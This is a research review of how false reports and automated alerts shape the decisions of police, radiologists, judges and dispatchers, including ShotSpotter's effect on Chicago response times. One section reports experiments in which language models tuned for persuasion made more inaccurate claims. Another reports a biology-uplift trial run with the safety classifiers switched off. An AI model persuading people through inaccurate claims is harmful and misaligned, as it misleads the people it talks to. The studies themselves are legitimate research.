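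The officers also seem not to have noticed the dispatch's influence. Taylor told Inlander's *Study* that they usually explained their decision by how the man took the object out of his pocket, and that none mentioned the dispatch. An investigator who relied on such interviews would blame the man's movement and have no reason to look at the dispatch. Experience didn't help either, according to the dagblog article, where Taylor says the effect held even for members of SWAT teams.

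Taylor explains the result by confirmation bias, in which people hold on to their first understanding of an event and pick out whatever fits it. But it makes sense to believe a dispatcher on an ordinary shift, and each officer saw only one scene and could not know that the experimenter had paired messages with objects at random. Waiting for a clear view is also dangerous because people react slowly. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* cites an experiment in which suspects with a gun pointed at the ground took 360 milliseconds on average to raise it and fire, while officers who were already aiming at them took 380 to respond.

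### What the percentages can't tell us

The 62 per cent figure can't be taken as a rate for real streets. *Dispatch Information and Police Use of Force* (Johnson, 2017) cites a count of at least 96 unarmed men whom US police fatally shot in 2015. If officers on patrol shot anywhere near 28 per cent of the people who reached for a phone in front of them, the number would be far higher. Taylor's scene was deliberately ambiguous, with a fast draw and a pointed object, and it gave officers few options besides shooting or holding fire. On a real call, they can often park further away, take cover and talk.

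Error rates also vary widely between scenes. In *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios*, Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück (2024) put 52 German police cadets through video scenarios and reported no mistaken shootings. If almost nobody in a simulator shoots an unarmed person, a false report would have to be very persuasive to do measurable harm there.

Forepaugh (2020), in *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming*, ran undergraduates through realistic simulations and, unlike Taylor, found that those who expected a threat were no more likely to shoot an unarmed suspect. They also made more accurate decisions. This suggests that a warning doesn't always make people too quick to shoot, but the sample was small and included no police officers. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it isn't enough to overturn Taylor's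 result.

### Where in the decision a report has its effect

A false report could lead to a mistaken shooting in two quite different ways. The officer might arrive already inclined to shoot, or might arrive neutral and then misread the object. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, which also begins with Tamir Rice, separated the two with a drift diffusion model. This is a standard model in psychology for quick choices between two options. It treats the decision as a running total of noisy evidence, which rises with every sign of a gun and falls with every sign of something harmless. When the total reaches an upper line the person shoots, and when it reaches a lower line the person decides not to. The model has four parts:

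- The starting point is where the total stands before the object comes into view. It represents any leaning that the person brought along.
- The drift rate is the average speed and direction in which the evidence then moves the total.
- The threshold is the distance between the two lines. A cautious person sets them far apart and takes longer to decide.
- The non-decision time covers everything else, such as moving a finger.

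Put the lower line at 0, the upper line at *a* and the starting point at *z*, and let the drift rate be *v*, which is negative when the evidence points away from shooting. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

chance of shooting = (1 − e^(−2*vz*)) / (1 − e^(−2*va*)).

Researchers estimate these quantities from both people's choices and their response times. The times matter because a starting point close to the upper line produces many very fast mistakes, whereas weak evidence slows correct decisions as well.

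Johnson and colleagues used a much simpler task than Taylor's. Participants had two seconds to read a message such as "The suspect is an armed Black male." They then saw one or more empty backgrounds, followed by a photograph of a man holding either a handgun or something harmless, such as a wallet or a drink can. They had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". The message always gave the man's race correctly. On half of the trials it also said he was armed, which was true 75 per cent of the time, and participants knew that this information would sometimes be wrong. When the message didn't mention a weapon, 25 per cent of the men had one.

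The first study compared 51 officers with 102 students. A later study repeated the task with 118 students and with 100 more officers, who did it either with or without messages. The error rates below are for the officers in the later study who got messages.

| Officers' errors in Johnson and colleagues | Man had a gun (officer held fire) | Man had a harmless object (officer shot) |
|---|---|---|
| Message said he was armed | 14.5% | 21.7% |
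| Message gave only his race | 25.0% | 13.3% |

The report of a weapon changed the drift rate. When the report was correct, evidence for shooting built up faster. When it was wrong, evidence for holding fire built up more slowly, as though the wallet had become harder to recognise. Both groups showed this pattern in both studies.

The starting point also moved, but people who had read that a man was armed unexpectedly began slightly closer to *not* shooting. To check whether the model was at fault, Johnson and colleagues ran another study in which 102 students earned points for shooting in one block and for holding fire in the other. There the starting point moved towards whichever choice earned more points, as it should. The researchers' best guess is that people given dispatch reports knew the reports were sometimes wrong and overcorrected. Several officers and students did say they had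 tried to ignore them.

An example with an unarmed man shows how a more cautious starting point can still lead to more shootings. The change in starting point is about as large as the one Johnson and colleagues estimated for officers in the later study, and the change in drift rate is about as large as their estimate for all participants. The other numbers are invented.

| Invented example, *a* = 1 | Starting point | Drift rate | Chance of shooting |
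|---|---|---|---|
| No report of a weapon | 0.50 | −2.0 | 12% |
| False report changes only the starting point | 0.43 | −2.0 | 9% |
| False report changes only the drift rate | 0.50 | −1.2 | 23% |
| False report changes both | 0.43 | −1.2 | 18% |

If the guess about overcorrection is right, warning officers that alerts are unreliable may not solve the problem. The participants had that warning, and it may well have made them more careful before the man appeared, but it did not protect them once they were looking at him. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a report changes the question people ask, from what the man is holding to whether he is holding a gun. They didn't measure where anyone looked, so this remains a hypothesis, though eye-tracking research offers some support. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (Li and Cui, 2026) reviews 15 eye-tracking studies and warns of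 "shooting before seeing", in which officers act on what they expect before they see what is there. It also reports that training made officers' gaze more efficient and their responses faster but had limited effects on the accuracy of experienced officers.

Richard Frayne, a retired police superintendent, objects in *Use-Of-Force Decision-Making Processes* (Frayne and Clawson, 2023) that participants in this task judged a still picture of a man who wasn't doing anything. He points out that officers don't normally shoot people just for having a gun, and that behaviour matters most. This is a good reason to distrust the error rates as predictions. It weakens the finding about drift less, because Taylor's officers watched a moving man make a threatening gesture and the effect of a false report was, if anything, larger.

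### Race

The same studies tested whether a message about the suspect changes the influence of his race. Without a message, students shot 23 per cent of unarmed Black men and 18 per cent of unarmed White men, and in the model, this bias appeared in their drift rates. For officers without a message, the bias was in the starting point, which was a little closer to shooting when the man was Black. This hardly affected their decisions, because they set their thresholds higher and were better at telling guns from other objects.

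When a message gave the man's race in advance, Johnson and colleagues no longer detected either bias. They suggest that two seconds' notice gives people time to suppress a stereotype, or that any accurate information makes the situation less ambiguous, so people rely less on the stereotype. The evidence is stronger for students than for officers. For officers whose message mentioned both race and a weapon, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a bias as large as the one without messages.

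More realistic simulators have given conflicting results. In *Reverse Racism Effect*, James, James and Vila (2016) found that 80 officers were less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed White ones. *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator*, by Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues, tested 659 officers in Milwaukee and found more mistaken shootings of unarmed Black suspects, but only when the suspects were not antagonistic. This time the officers' bias was in the drift rate. They heard some dispatch information before every scene, so having information does not reliably remove the influence of race. However, the dispatch summaries seem to have described the incident rather than the person's race.

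The Milwaukee study is the largest of these experiments, but it doesn't replicate Taylor's, because officers always got the same dispatch information for a given scene, such as a minor traffic offence or an identified suspect in an armed robbery. The type of scene strongly affected how inclined officers were to shoot from the outset, but the effect of the dispatch can't be separated from that of the dark street or the man's behaviour.

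### When a report of a gun reduces mistakes

Correct information helped in both sets of experiments. Taylor's officers made fewer than a quarter as many mistakes when they correctly expected a phone. In Johnson and colleagues' task a correct report of a weapon cut officers' errors on armed men by 10.5 percentage points, while a false one raised their errors on unarmed men by 8.4. Whether such reports do more good than harm therefore depends on their precision, *p*. If both kinds of error count equally, a report of a weapon reduces mistakes when

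10.5*p* > 8.4(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 44 per cent. At the 75 per cent precision in the experiment, officers made about 16 errors per hundred reports, compared with 22 at the error rates for messages that gave only race. With reports as unreliable as the alerts from the hypothetical break-in detector, of which 9 per cent were true, the same arithmetic gives 21 errors instead of 14. And if shooting an unarmed person is five times as bad as failing to shoot an armed one, precision has to reach 80 per cent before the reports are worth having.

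These thresholds are rough, partly because officers would probably learn to discount a source that was wrong nine times out of ten. The comparison also isn't neutral, because a message that mentioned no weapon gave participants reason to think a gun was unlikely. There was less to gain from a correct warning in Taylor's scene, since all the officers shot the man with the gun whatever they had heard, and a warning could only have made them faster. But Taylor had the impression that officers who expected a phone fired much later when a gun came out, so a false all-clear could also endanger the officer.

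In Taylor's experiment, officers made the fewest mistakes when they were told that the man had a phone. Automated alerts rarely include this kind of information. A weapon-detection camera sends an alert only when its software detects a gun, so officers get information that raises the risk to an unarmed person but nothing that would lower it. Someone watching the camera feed could tell officers that the object was a phone, provided that the correction reached them in time.

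### From a dispatcher's voice to an automated alert

Participants in all of these experiments took the messages to be ordinary dispatch information. Taylor told Inlander that information from another officer would work the same way, but neither his experiment nor Johnson and colleagues' varied the source. Officers might trust a camera more than a frightened caller, though they might trust it less after a month of false alerts.

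The source of some alerts may not matter much, because officers never learn it. If a dispatcher says that a man appears to be holding a gun, officers hear the same words whether the report came from a neighbour or from software, such as the system whose alert led to police being sent to a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. Taylor's experiment applies fairly directly to such alerts, which describe an object in a particular person's hand.

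Taylor's experiment applies less well to gunshot alerts, which report gunfire at a location without describing anyone. Priming could be weaker because no individual matches the report, or it could extend to more people because everyone on the street is a possible match. Taylor's officers had a description and a single man who fitted it, so his results don't favour either possibility. A gunshot alert is also a stronger claim than his update, since it reports that a gun has already been fired.

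Human reports are a flawed standard for comparison. Johnson and colleagues note that callers sometimes invent a weapon to get a faster response, a motive that doesn't apply to a camera. They also estimate that officers had some dispatch information before 64 per cent of the shootings in the *Guardian*'s database, and information about whether the person was armed before 55 per cent.

Johnson and colleagues propose that dispatchers ask callers how sure they are and pass the answer on to officers. Gillooly (2020), who studied how call-takers assess risk, likewise concluded that preserving a caller's uncertainty could improve what happens when police arrive. This should be easier with software, which already has a score for every alert. But the experiments don't show whether it would work. Participants who knew in general that reports could be wrong still made more mistakes after false ones,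 and nobody in either experiment was told of any doubt about the particular man in front of them, such as "probably fake".

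## Experiments on people who take advice from software

In Johnson and colleagues' shooting task, false reports misled people even though they knew that some reports were false. But they had well under a second to respond. Most people who get advice from software have longer, and psychologists have spent about thirty years testing whether they use the time to catch the software's mistakes.

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it.

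### Early experiments in aviation and radiology

*Automation*, Skitka's 1990s report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Skitka warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

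Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to report, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, which they put at about 82 per cent on average when it was 94 per cent.

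They still did better overall than the students who had no help. The middle row below is the difference between the other two.

| Average correct responses in Skitka's experiment | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Where the aid was right, it raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points. Where it failed, it lowered that chance by about 52. If the aid is right on a share *q* of events, it does more good than harm when

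13*q* > 52(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above 80 per cent. This is a rough figure, because the 12 events seem to have been easier than the rest and students might have relied less on a worse aid. But it shows how an aid can cause many new errors and still be worth having, provided that it is right most of the time.

Radiologists were among the first professionals to work with software of this kind. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a human reader to judge. A British trial with 50 readers found that the marks made no significant difference to how many cancers they caught or how many healthy women they recalled. But the trial included few cancers that the software had missed. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a harder set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*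 (2004). Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the software had failed to mark 20 of the cancers in the right place.

Twenty readers who saw the software's output recalled 52 per cent of the cancers, while nineteen who saw the same films without it recalled 68 per cent. The gap was widest for cancers on films the software had not marked at all. After Alberdi and colleagues set aside six cancers that were probably invisible on any film, readers with the software recalled 33 per cent of the cancers on unmarked films, and readers without it recalled 54 per cent.

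The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and no clinic would see so many missed cancers, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to practice. The likely mechanism is still relevant to alerts. The software usually put about two marks on every case, many of them on healthy tissue, so readers apparently took a film without marks as a sign that there was no cancer, though the software wasn't designed to rule cancer out. A dispatcher could make the same mistake by doubting a resident who reports gunfire on a street where the detectors have picked up nothing.

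### What later experiments found

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

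| Radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped here, unlike in Taylor's shooting experiment, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The table exaggerates the damage from wrong advice. Its left-hand column shows how radiologists did with correct advice, so some of the drop is the loss of that help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that compared both kinds of advice with a baseline. Correct advice improved the chances of a correct decision by a factor of ten (presumably in the odds), and wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline.

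People may follow advice regardless of who gives it. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all of the medical advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whatever its label. It also cites research in which people punished a machine's errors more harshly than a human expert's identical ones, so the question isn't settled. If Gaube and colleagues are right, replacing a human adviser with software would neither create nor solve the problem of people following inaccurate advice.

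How often people defer depends heavily on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified something, saw a recommendation, and could then change their answer. Neither group's rate of switching to follow a wrong recommendation exceeded 9 per cent. That is far below any rate in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

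Some of the evidence for automation bias also comes from people with little reason to care. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. The bias was much weaker in studies that did find it among experts doing realistic tasks. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists are an exception, perhaps because they first saw ten correct suggestions in a row.

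A randomised trial in working clinics had results consistent with the survey's. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists, and looked for signs that the doctors were copying its assessments. A classifier did barely better than chance at identifying which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help, and the two groups of doctors showed no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but these comparisons could easily miss a handful of cases in which a doctor adopted a serious mistake.

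### People who follow advice selectively

The EDPS example of officers who frequently went along with a risk tool doesn't show whether they deferred to it or agreed with it. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) tested this with Dutch police officers and a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional intuition. Because they didn't follow the system blindly, they could reject some of its faulty recommendations, but they would also reject a sound one that went against a prejudice.

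In experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants saw a prediction of how a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Participants showed no automation bias in general, and treated predictions from algorithms and human experts alike. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear in a later experiment with civil servants, possibly because a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made them wary.

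Selective adherence is a problem for using people as a filter because it affects which errors get through. Suppose an alert system makes as many false accusations against one group as against another. If reviewers dismiss 80 per cent of the false accusations against the first group, which surprise them, and 40 per cent of those against the second, which fit their expectations, three times as many false accusations get through against the second group. The software would pass an audit for equal error rates, and the reviewers could show that they often overruled it.

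Judges also depart from software's recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the introduction of risk scores into felony sentencing in Virginia. The scores changed how judges sentenced people, but judges systematically departed from the associated recommendations, which suggests that they had aims other than those the algorithm was designed to serve. Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

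### Why ignored advice limits both harm and benefit

A report can change what happens only by changing somebody's decision. If a judge would have passed the same sentence without the software's score, the score did neither harm nor good in that case. A person who ignores a system therefore prevents its mistakes from doing harm, but also loses the benefit of whatever it gets right.

Ignoring good advice from software can lead to worse decisions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an experiment in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model performed well alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes this as a common pattern. When the software is better than the person, the two together usually do better than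 the person alone but worse than the software alone. The article's explanations include people's need to feel useful and their tendency to underestimate the software's accuracy.

Simple arithmetic shows why the pattern is hard to avoid. In a lung cancer study that In-Mind cites, experienced doctors were right about 60 per cent of the time and the software 80 per cent. If each decision is a yes or a no, and both are right on 50 cases in every hundred (an invented figure), then the software alone is right on 30 cases, the doctor alone on 10, and neither on the other 10.

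A doctor who defers to the software in half of their disagreements, with no idea which of them is right, gets 50 + 15 + 5 = 70 cases right. To beat the software, the doctor must overrule it in more of the 10 cases where it is wrong than of the 30 where it is right. This means rejecting its wrong answers at more than three times the rate of its right ones. The ratio rises as the software improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to overrule by mistake.

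Software that sends alerts to police is often less accurate than the people who receive them. A dispatcher who dismissed every alert from the hypothetical break-in detector would usually be right, but would also dismiss the alerts about real break-ins.

### Ways to keep people thinking

Designers have tried to make people reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice. The best-supported method, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to make people decide before they see the software's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises research on people before testing similar measures on language models, reports that this method reduces over-reliance. West Point's participants also answered before they saw a recommendation, which may partly explain why so few switched to a wrong answer.

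Asking people to look for themselves first is probably not enough to keep software from swaying their judgment. Alberdi and colleagues' readers were told to study the films in the normal way before turning to the computer's output, and they still caught fewer cancers than readers without it. They didn't have to write down an opinion first, so a reader who half-noticed a shadow could see that the computer hadn't marked it and decide it had never looked suspicious.

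Forcing also takes time, and someone who has committed to an answer may stick to it even when the software is right. By the arithmetic above, forcing helps a team beat good software only if it makes people reject a much larger share of the software's wrong answers than of its right ones, which a fall in over-reliance alone doesn't show.

Explaining the software's recommendations is a more popular remedy, but it has a worse record. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the software's answer is easy compared with doing the task unaided. Explanations did not change how much the Dutch officers trusted the system's recommendations. This makes sense if people often treat an explanation as a sign of competence instead of checking it. A dispatcher who is told only that a sound has the acoustic profile of gunfire has nothing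 to check, but one who knows what a firework sounds like might be able to check the claim by listening to a recording.

That suggests giving people evidence instead of a verdict, but the mammography software already did this. It marked places on a film and left the diagnosis to the reader, and readers still seem to have inferred a verdict from its output. When software selects which evidence to show, people can also draw conclusions from what it leaves out.

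Software can also report how sure it is, as Johnson and colleagues suggested callers do. In-Mind notes that people often struggle to combine percentages with their own judgement, and suggests categories such as low, medium and high confidence.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, look at the person's role instead of the wording. In their example, a route planner could present one route for the driver to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work with the driver from the start on where and when to travel. They argue that the accept-or-reject role leaves people most exposed to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage to stop the process. Their argument is theoretical, but it fits the experiments reasonably well. It also implies that people who review alerts are especially exposed to these problems, because they usually only accept or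 reject.

### Chatbots that set out to persuade

All of this research concerns advice that is wrong by accident. An adviser that chooses its words for their effect, like the medical software that frightens patients into surgery, poses a different danger. Experimenters have now built an adviser of this kind.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the participants' views with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

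In one condition, a model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn. A second model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, predicted how much each reply would persuade the participant, and the system sent the one with the highest score. This made open-source models more persuasive and less accurate.

| Change to the model | Persuasion, in points | Accurate claims, in percentage points |
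|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasion (open-source models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful persuasive conversations (same models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The most effective of eight instructions told the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But it also reduced the share of accurate claims made by the March version of GPT-4o from 78 to 62 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, with nearly 30 per cent of claims inaccurate, compared with averages of 9.4 points and 16 per cent.

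The number of checkable claims affected persuasion most, and models that made more of them got more of them wrong. A developer who optimised only for influence could therefore reduce accuracy without meaning to. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

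A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with professional and competitive persuaders. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not make the debaters significantly more persuasive. The AI lost its advantage over them when it had to write as briefly and slowly as a person, but it still persuaded people as well as a coached debater did.

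In the same experiments, participants hardly noticed errors in conversations about unfamiliar policy questions. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the speaker had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims just as often as from accurate ones.

AI also affected what people did with their money. Participants who talked with an AI gave Save the Children 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, compared with 6.6 pence more for those who talked with professional fundraisers.

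These models had instructions to persuade, and the participants had agreed to a paid conversation. The results show how much influence a system can have through text alone, but not that an ordinary assistant tries to persuade people. Most of the effect also faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, a longer gap than daily chatbot users have between conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

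### Help for people who intend harm

Karnofsky worried most about a tool that gives correct answers to someone who would misuse them. Researchers have tested this risk most directly in biology, because a chatbot that explained laboratory work well enough might let a beginner make a dangerous virus.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together represent building a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the developers' safety classifiers switched off.

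Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not significant. The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with it and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot.

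So few people finished that the trial probably would not have detected a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have given no help or quite a lot, but a dramatic effect is unlikely for those models and users.

Beginners gain much more when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The difference between the two results suggests that manual skill, equipment and practice still limited what people could do with the answers. This somewhat supports the reporting restriction, because the need for a person to carry out the work stopped most attempts.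 But the restriction protects least against people who already have the skills, and Hong and colleagues studied only people who lacked them.

The models in the trial are also well out of date, so Hong and colleagues' result is weak evidence about what beginners could do with current models. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the one for weapons that are not new. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. Anthropic's judgments are a developer's assessments of what a model might enable, and they don't replace a new laboratory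 trial.

### Officers with seconds to decide

Very little of this research put people under the pressure that a patrol officer faces. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, finds the existing research ambiguous on whether time pressure makes people defer more, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. The experiments on dispatch priming are better evidence about the moment of a shooting than any of the studies of doctors or judges.

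The effort of checking probably matters more than time pressure alone. People in the annotation experiment let errors stand when correcting them took a little extra work. Skitka's students followed most of the faulty aid's wrong instructions, even though perfectly reliable gauges were on the same screen. An officer on a dark street who doubts a report of a gun has nothing as reliable to check it against, and can check it only at some personal risk.

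Selective adherence may carry over more directly, since the Dutch participants were police officers. If officers believe reports that match their expectations, they will be more likely to question a false alert on a street they think of as safe than on one where they already expect trouble. But that experiment used a mock-up and gave participants time to think, so this prediction needs testing.

The persuasion results hardly apply to an officer in a patrol car, who reads an alert of a sentence or two rather than arguing with a chatbot for nine minutes. They apply better to an investigator who spends an afternoon asking a chatbot about a suspect.

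Making people judge before they see the software's answer cannot help the officers either, because the alert is the reason they are on the street. It could help someone who acts earlier, such as an employee who reviews gunshot recordings. That person could write down what a recording sounds like before seeing the software's classification, which would delay the response by a few seconds.

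## Natural experiments on police dispatch

Simulators can show how a false report affects one officer facing one man, but not how a police force copes with 70 reports a day when it has to send someone to each. Researchers have studied that using natural experiments, in which chance or an administrative decision divides calls or neighbourhoods into groups much as an experimenter would.

### Call-takers and the priority code

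A 911 call-taker enters a code for the problem, and the code affects the dispatch priority. Several codes may fit the same call. Gillooly, a former call-taker, described to the writer Andrea Grant a call-taker who has seconds to code a mental health call as a "suicidal subject" (high priority), a "welfare check" (lower), or an "emotionally disturbed person" (lower still).

In *Lights and Sirens*, Gillooly (2022) measured how a call-taker's choice of priority affects the officers who respond. Some call-takers code the same types of call as high priority more often than others do, a tendency Gillooly calls alarmism. Callers cannot choose who answers, so the study could compare similar calls that reached more and less alarmist call-takers. Comparing high-priority calls with the rest would not have separated the effect of the coding from the greater danger of the calls themselves. The study used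 20,764 calls about mental health crises and public assaults to a dispatch centre in southeast Michigan. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, it covered 31 call-takers, and neither the caller's problem, the season nor the neighbourhood predicted whether a call would reach an alarmist one.

Some invented numbers show how the method works. Suppose an alarmist call-taker codes 40 per cent of calls as high priority and a calmer colleague codes 30 per cent. Officers at the scene then code 20.0 per cent of the first group as high priority and 15.8 per cent of the second. The two groups of calls were alike on average, so the 10 extra points at dispatch produced 4.2 extra points at the scene:

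effect = (20.0 − 15.8) / (40 − 30) = 0.42.

Statisticians call this an instrumental-variable estimate. Gillooly used it to get the 42-percentage-point figure mentioned in connection with the Tamir Rice broadcast. The effects were strongest in mental health calls. The estimate applies to calls on which call-takers might disagree, not to those they would all code as urgent.

Gillooly concludes that the code primes officers to see danger, but two other mechanisms could contribute. An alarmist call-taker may also write a more frightening description, in which case the 42 points include the effect of that description. And a high-priority code may bring police sooner, while a crisis is still going on, so the officers who code it as urgent may be right. The outcome is also only how officers code the incident, and nobody has yet shown that they use more force when an alarmist call-taker answered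 the call.

### From gunshot sensor to patrol car

A gunshot alert skips the call-taker, so its priority depends on a rule that somebody wrote beforehand. The best-known system is ShotSpotter, from the company SoundThinking. Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, describe how it worked in Chicago:

1. Microphones on buildings and light-posts pick up a bang. Software judges whether it sounds like gunfire and works out the location by comparing what several microphones heard.
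2. An employee at the company's review centre checks the recording.
3. If the employee confirms it, the company sends the time, the location and the number of shots to a police support centre in Chicago.
4. The support centre tells the city's dispatchers, who send officers immediately.
5. The officers search the area within 25 metres of the location for victims, witnesses and evidence such as shell casings.

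Chicago gave every alert Priority 1, the class for an imminent threat to life, injury or major property damage. The only higher class is rarely used and is for police and firefighters in danger. An alert therefore had the same priority as a call about a beating in progress, and the same patrol cars answered both.

The software did not require the city to treat every alert as Priority 1. The city could have sent the same alerts to dispatchers as Priority 2, or reserved Priority 1 for alerts supported by a 911 call. It had a good reason for its choice, since someone may be wounded where a gun has been fired. But its rule turned each report into an urgent police response and left dispatchers almost nothing to decide.

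### What happened to other emergency calls

Topper and Ferrazares, economists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, asked what became of the other people waiting for those patrol cars. Chicago switched ShotSpotter on in 12 of its 22 police districts, one after another, between January 2017 and May 2018. This allowed a difference-in-differences comparison. If *A* is the average wait in districts that got the system and *B* the average wait in districts without it, then

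effect = (*A* after − *A* before) − (*B* after − *B* before).

If waits rose from four minutes to six in the first group and from four to five in the second, the estimate would be one minute. The subtraction removes lasting differences between districts and changes that affected the whole city. The estimate is right only if waits in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

The data cover 3.6 million Priority 1 calls from 2016 to 2022 and leave out the alerts themselves.

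| Priority 1 calls in Topper and Ferrazares | Average | Change with ShotSpotter | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from call to dispatch | 4 min 42 s | +64 s | +23% |
| Time from call to arrival | 12 min 51 s | +103 s | +13% |
| Share ending in an arrest | 2.5% | −0.23 points | −9% |

When a system is rolled out in stages, an ordinary regression can give biased estimates because it compares districts that get the system later with districts that already have it. A method that avoids this comparison gave slightly larger estimated delays of 72 and 121 seconds.

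Police also took 69 seconds longer to reach calls for emergency medical services. Chicago's ambulance crews wait for police if a scene may be dangerous, so some patients probably waited longer for treatment, though nobody has counted how many.

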